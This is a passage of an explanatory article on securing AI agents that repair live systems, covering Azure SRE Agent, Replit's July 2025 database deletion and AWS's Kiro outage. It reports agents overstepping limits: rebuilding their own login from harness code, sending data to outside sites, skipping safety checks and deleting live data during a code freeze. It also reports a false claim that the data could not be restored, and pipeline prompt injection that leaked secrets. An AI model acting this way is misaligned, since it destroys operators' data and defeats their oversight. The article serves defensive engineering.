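Build machines need the same care, because they run the code that the agent changed and often hold the keys for publishing it. A company can run the build and tests in a new sandbox that has no credentials, then have a separate machine sign and publish the result without running any of the project's code.

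## Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent and other agents that repair live systems

Some agents repair production systems, so they need access to those systems. One is the Azure SRE Agent, which Microsoft runs on its own services and sells to customers of Azure, its cloud platform. SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running. In August 2026 Microsoft published *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, in which two of its engineers, Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, explain what went wrong in early versions and how the company rebuilt the agent.

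### What the agent does

When a monitoring system raises an alert, the agent reads logs, performance figures, recent code changes and notes on earlier incidents to find the cause. It can then propose a repair or carry one out. Its tools include git, kubectl (which controls Kubernetes) and az, the command-line program for managing Azure.

Azure SRE Agent can run almost any az command, according to *Execute Mitigations* in Microsoft's product documentation. It can restart a website, resize a virtual machine or give an account a new role. The software around the model blocks deletion commands, as well as all commands for Key Vault, the Azure service that stores passwords and keys.

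A new agent has read-only access. An administrator must grant write access, which may cover one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription. Microsoft recommends subscription-wide write access only for development and testing. The administrator also chooses whether the agent makes no changes, asks a person to approve each one, or acts by itself.

### Approval and standing credentials

Mehta and Agarwal write that a person who has to approve every meaningful action is "still operating the system one click at a time". The agent may make hundreds of tool calls during one incident and change its plan between any two of them. Approving only the plan would leave those calls unchecked, and people who approve every call soon stop reading carefully.

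Approval also takes time. *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent* (Samaddar, 2026) describes a test in which a virtual machine's processor was overloaded. The agent acknowledged the alert after two seconds and asked to run a command to list the busiest programs. The command changed nothing, but the agent waited 32 minutes for a person to approve it. The rest of the diagnosis and the repair took about seven minutes.

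Standing credentials, which stay valid whether or not the agent has a task, let it work without waiting. But they also let it make mistakes without waiting, and Microsoft describes four early failures that involved no attacker:

- The agent's GitHub token expired during a test. It read the source code of its own harness, rebuilt the login procedure, asked a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens for later use.
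- The agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no tool for reading images. It sent the test image to a free text-recognition site on the internet.
- It came across a password in a customer's code and included it in its report. It also stored the password in its memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- Its instructions called for five safety checks before it shut down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third. The agent remembered a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe, and went ahead.

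Removing compilers or package managers would not have prevented any of these failures. In the second, the agent lacked a tool and found a bad substitute over an open network. The fourth is the hardest to prevent, because the agent had permission to shut machines down and was supposed to use it.

### The controls Microsoft moved into the runtime

The early agent kept its harness, tools and credentials on the same machine that ran the model's code, so that code could read or change the software that was supposed to control it. Microsoft now runs the harness separately and gives each agent a microVM for commands and code. The agent can start any program and install packages there, but a network control outside the microVM, which the agent cannot change, blocks every destination not on an approved list.

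Tools such as git and az still need to log in, so Microsoft added a credential proxy. The tool receives a meaningless code instead of a password, and the proxy exchanges it for a real, short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each code works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. An agent updating one branch of a project could not reuse the code to change the project's settings.

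A third control determines which changes need a person's approval. Under the rule in force in August, the agent can read without approval, needs approval for every change, and cannot delete anything. Microsoft is building a separate program to replace this rule with a judgement of risk based on the operation, the target and whether the evidence is current. It could let the agent restart a spare test machine, but not shut down an important server on incomplete evidence. Mehta and Agarwal say this is the least settled part of the design.

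The fourth control deals with colleagues who share an agent. Without it, someone with few permissions could ask the agent to do something that only an administrator may do, or teach it something that changes how it behaves in an administrator's later session. Microsoft therefore sets up the agent's tools, memory and credentials according to who is asking. The agent may have less authority than that person but never more.

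Together these controls would have stopped the first two failures but not the third, because a file the agent has permission to read can contain a password as ordinary text. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model, but it can remove only those it detects.

Microsoft has also found ways around its own controls. In one case, the agent could carry out a blocked action through a different tool. In another, an MCP server could expand what its tools did after Microsoft had approved it. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) records a flaw in the agent's gateway, which is outside the microVM.

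Customers may not get all of this protection automatically. In June 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed unrestricted network access as the default, although it recommended a private network for production. The August article describes restricted access as the default. Microsoft may have changed the default in between, but administrators should check their own setting.

### One repair, from alert to completed change

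In Samaddar's other test, a script cut a website off from its database by turning off the database server's public network access. The agent had to ask before making changes.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Tool | Permission the step needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.59 a.m. | An alert reported that the website was failing, and the agent acknowledged it one second later | Azure's monitoring service | To receive alerts |
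| 8.00 to 8.05 | The agent found that all 80 recent calls to the database had failed | Log queries | To read logs |
| 8.05 to 8.08 | It confirmed that the website could find the database server and open a connection to it | Two network testing commands | To run tests from the website |
| 8.08 to 8.10 | It found that public access was off | az, to show the server's settings | To read settings |
| 8.16 | Samaddar approved a repair | The approval button | A person's consent |
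| 8.17 | The agent turned public access on and added a firewall rule | az, to change the server and its firewall | To change the database server |
| 8.20 | It found that all 65 new calls had succeeded | Log queries | To read logs |

The agent needed write access for about a minute. But according to Samaddar's set-up instructions, it requests Contributor access to the whole resource group, which lets it change anything there. An agent set up this way has that access throughout the investigation, and only the approval rule stops it from making changes earlier.

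Under the design Microsoft described in August, az would run in the microVM without a real credential. The proxy would supply one only for approved changes. If the agent read a malicious instruction in a log at 8.05, it would have no credential to leak and couldn't change the database without a new approval.

The repair left the database server more exposed. Samaddar chose the fastest of the agent's three options, which lets any Azure service connect to the server, though the service would still have to log in. Samaddar recommends a stricter option for production. In a real company, somebody might have turned public access off on purpose, and the agent would then have restored the service by undoing a security measure. Requiring approval helps only if the person approving the repair knows why the setting was there or takes the time to find out.

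### The results Microsoft gives

Microsoft reported in March 2026 that it had more than 1,300 agents running on its own services and was saving 20,000 engineering hours a month. In April, AbdulAziz (2026) reported in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows* that the agent had handled more than 35,000 incidents by itself in nine months. For Azure App Service, which hosts websites, bringing an incident under control took 3 minutes with the agent, compared with an average of 40.5 hours for people working alone.

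According to Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026), by August the agent had processed more than 1.5 million incidents across more than 3,000 services and resolved up to half of them without human intervention. That could mean as many as 750,000 resolved incidents, more than twenty times the April figure. Microsoft may have begun counting differently, since "processed" could include any alert the agent looked at.

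The August claim is also hard to reconcile with the rule that every change needs approval, and Microsoft does not explain how both can be true. Many incidents may be false alarms or end without a repair, and some teams may use the mode that lets the agent act without approval.

AbdulAziz didn't say whether the people and the agent in the App Service comparison handled the same kinds of incident. If the agent took the simpler ones, that would explain some of the difference. These announcements are good evidence that a company can run such an agent on a very large scale. They are weak evidence about its safety, because Microsoft sells the product and none of them includes how often a repair failed or made an incident worse.

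### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service where people build apps by describing them to an AI agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was testing it when the agent deleted his app's live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without permission. According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

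The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that the app was a demonstration, though Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

Replit's database setup explains the incident better than the agent's statement that it had "panicked", which much of the press coverage quoted. According to heise online, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. An agent that builds an app has to create, change and delete tables, and here every such command acted on live data. A model's account of its own behaviour is poor evidence, and this model had just been wrong about the backups.

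The main cause was therefore that development and production shared one database. The agent had to work on that database to build apps, so taking away its database tool or giving it a narrower credential would have made it useless for that job. The code freeze did not help because it was an instruction to the model, and nothing in the software enforced it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced automatic separation of the development and production databases and a planning-only mode for the agent. According to Replit's documentation, the agent can now modify the development database but not the production one, and it can read live data only through a separate copy.

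Replit applies changes to the live database's structure when the user publishes the app. It warns the user about any changes that might remove data, lets them test the app on a copy of the database with the changes made, and waits for their approval. This is much safer, but publishing still deletes the data in a renamed column if the user does not confirm that it was only renamed.

Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original, the copy and their published versions all used one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's was deleted. Users can still create the same problem by connecting an app to an outside database that holds live data.

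### Kiro, December 2025

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour outage of Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending. Engineers had let Kiro, AWS's AI coding agent, make changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to four people familiar with the matter cited in the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (February 2026).

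Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers involved had not asked a second person to approve the changes, as was normally required.

Amazon replied that the newspaper was wrong to blame AI. It attributed the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The event affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

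Amazon's published statement does not describe what Kiro did, so it does not contradict the report that Kiro deleted the environment. In both accounts, someone had permissions that they should not have had. The accounts differ on whether the agent made a difference.

A person with the same role could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but might well have hesitated or asked a colleague before deleting a live service to repair it. Deleting and rebuilding is often a sensible repair in development, where customers don't depend on the system. Amazon's remedy was to require peer review for access to production, which gives a second person a chance to object.

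The two sides also disagree about whether this was an isolated event. The Financial Times reported a second outage involving an Amazon AI tool, which Amazon called "entirely false" as far as AWS was concerned. Fortune (2026) describes a similar dispute in March, when internal documents initially listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents. According to CNBC, somebody deleted that reference before a meeting. Amazon says only one of those incidents involved AI, and that AI did not cause it.

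In the December outage, Kiro was able to delete the environment because it had an engineer's role. Anyone with that role could have done the same through AWS's ordinary management interface, without a shell or a compiler. The engineers had asked Kiro to change a live system, so it was not a development agent that reached production by accident.

Docker argues that its sandboxes would have prevented the outage. Its step-by-step account, including the engineer's exact request, appears in neither Amazon's statement nor the Financial Times report, so those details are doubtful. Docker's proposed set-up would probably have worked, but mostly because it gives the agent a read-only credential, which the customer has to create in AWS. A microVM protects the machine the agent runs on, but it doesn't stop the agent from remotely deleting a cloud service that it has permission to delete.

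### Three designs for a repair agent

Suppose the company with the billing agent wants a second agent to keep the billing service running. It could give this agent a shell on the live machine, give it a fixed set of narrow operations, or only let it propose changes that go through the normal release process.

**A shell** suits the widest range of faults, because the agent can examine anything and try repairs that nobody planned for. It is also the riskiest option, since any mistake or malicious instruction takes effect immediately with the full permissions of the account. If the service runs in containers, a repair made in the shell disappears when the team replaces the container, so somebody still has to correct the image. A distroless image has no shell, though the agent could use a debug container.

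**Narrow operations** are small programs that each do one thing, such as restarting the billing service, adding up to four more containers or returning to the previous release. They run outside the agent's machine and hold their own credentials. The agent can choose an operation but cannot change what that operation does. If Kiro had been limited to narrow operations, it could not have deleted the environment unless someone had written an operation for that.

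An operation can also enforce its own conditions. Microsoft's agent shut down a virtual machine after running only three of its five safety checks, because the checks were only instructions to the model. If the shutdown operation ran all five checks itself and stopped when the logging service didn't respond, the agent could not skip any. This takes more work than writing instructions, and engineers have to decide in advance what makes a shutdown safe.

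**The release process** handles a repair like any other change. The agent edits the code or settings, automatic tests run, a person reviews the edit, and the pipeline installs it. The company gets a permanent fix and a record of it. But even a quick release may take longer than customers will tolerate during an outage, and some faults, such as a frozen program, do not require a code change.

| Incident | Shell on the live machine | Narrow operations | Normal release process |
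|---|---|---|---|
| The service has frozen | Yes | Yes, by restarting it | No |
| One program is using up the processor | Yes | Only if there is an operation for stopping it | Only the underlying bug |
| A new release is faulty | Temporarily | Yes, by returning to the old release | Yes, permanently |
| A network setting is wrong | Only with cloud credentials | Only if there is an operation for that setting | Yes, if the company keeps its settings with its code |
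| Customers' records are wrong | Yes, at high risk | Only for errors that someone foresaw | Yes, with a script tested on a copy |
| Nobody has seen the fault before | Often | The agent can collect evidence but seldom repair it | Yes, if the repair can wait |
| The release pipeline is broken | Often | Yes, if the operation does not use the pipeline | No |

Azure SRE Agent falls between the first two designs. A customer can give it a role that allows only certain actions, which makes az behave much like a set of narrow operations. With broader permissions, az can do far more. In Samaddar's test of the overloaded virtual machine, the agent used an az command that runs any PowerShell script on the machine. PowerShell is Microsoft's shell, so the agent could run shell commands on a live machine without logging in to it.

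Banning deletion does not make such a shell safe. During the test, the ban blocked Remove-Job, which would only have cleared background jobs from a list, but let the agent force two programs to stop. Stopping them was correct in this case, but the same command could have interrupted a payment run on another machine. Mehta and Agarwal acknowledge the problem, writing that "no policy can classify these from the command alone".

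Samaddar's written instructions for the agent had a similar weakness. One of the suggested commands would have stopped every PowerShell program that had used more than 60 seconds of processor time. Processor time accumulates from the moment a program starts, so a harmless backup script could pass that limit overnight. The agent stopped only the two programs it had identified, but a company should not rely on an agent to be more careful than its instructions.

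A repair agent may not need to make changes itself. In the database test, the diagnosis took about ten minutes and the repair commands took one. An agent with read-only access could have done the diagnosis and given the two commands to an engineer, who would have needed perhaps a minute or two more to run them. Microsoft's *azure sre agent*, a page of announcements, describes a November 2026 version that works this way. This version uses the engineer's own identity, asks before it reads anything and never changes the system, and Microsoft deletes its sandbox after each session. It would not help with a failure at night while the engineer is asleep.

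### The power of the release pipeline

The release process can give an agent powers that its own container does not have, which Goel calls privilege amplification. This design looks like the safest because the agent cannot touch production directly, but the agent may be able to influence the pipeline, which can.

The agent may be able to read a pipeline's logs, which sometimes contain tokens. It can write a script and then start a workflow that runs it with the pipeline's permissions. If one workflow can start another, the agent may also be able to deploy without the usual approval. An outsider can exploit any of these weaknesses by putting instructions in a code comment that the agent reads while reviewing a proposed change.

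Goel tested the danger with pipeline scripts that sent secrets out, and the secrets leaked in all ten runs. After Goel added a check on what the scripts were allowed to do, no secrets leaked, and the agent still completed every task. The runs were also shorter because the agent made fewer exploratory calls. A check designed for a known leak should stop that leak, so this result is little evidence of how well the check would work against a script written to evade it.

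The Nx attackers had already exploited the same weakness without an AI agent, when they used an automated check on proposed changes to start the project's publishing pipeline. A repair agent that can start workflows needs at least the protection that Nx lacked:

- The agent may propose a change but may not approve it, merge it or start a deployment.
- It may not edit the files that define the pipeline's steps, and the pipeline ignores any proposed edits to them until a person has accepted them.
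- Tests of a proposed change run on a machine without production credentials.
- The agent sees test results but not the logs of the deployment.

As alternatives to direct repair, Microsoft's documentation suggests having the agent open a work item, notify a team or start a GitHub Actions workflow. Opening a work item gives the agent no power over production, but starting a workflow may give it a great deal, depending on what the workflow does and whether the agent can choose the inputs. A workflow that only restarts the billing service limits the agent to that action, but if a workflow runs whatever script the agent supplies, the agent can run any command with the pipeline's credentials.

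### Temporary emergency access

Some faults are too unfamiliar for the narrow operations to fix and too urgent to wait for the release process. For these, many companies keep emergency access, which gives someone extra permissions for a short time and records what they do.

Microsoft has built a version into Azure SRE Agent:

1. The agent tries a command with its own identity, and Azure refuses it.
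2. The agent shows the user the command and explains that it lacks permission.
3. An administrator of the agent can click "Grant permissions". Other users see the message but cannot use the button.
4. The agent runs the command again with the administrator's credentials. If the administrator is not allowed to do this either, the command fails.
5. The result names the administrator who granted the permission.

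This resembles the arrangement at Amazon, where Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer. But here the administrator sees a particular command before lending any authority, while Kiro apparently had the engineer's permissions before it had decided what to do. The administrator still has to read the command closely, because the permission in Microsoft's example covers Azure's whole management interface, and the administrator can tell almost nothing from its name about what the agent is about to do.

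A company can limit the damage further with a separate emergency role that covers only the failing service and cannot delete data or backups. For the billing service, the role might last 30 minutes and require a second engineer's approval. It should expire automatically, because engineers are likely to forget to cancel it after an overnight outage.

The company also has to decide whether to give this access to the agent or to an engineer. An engineer is slower but can ask why a setting exists before changing it, and can run the agent's suggested commands one at a time. Giving the agent access makes sense mainly when the outage is doing serious harm, no engineer can respond quickly enough, and a recent backup would let the team reverse a bad repair.
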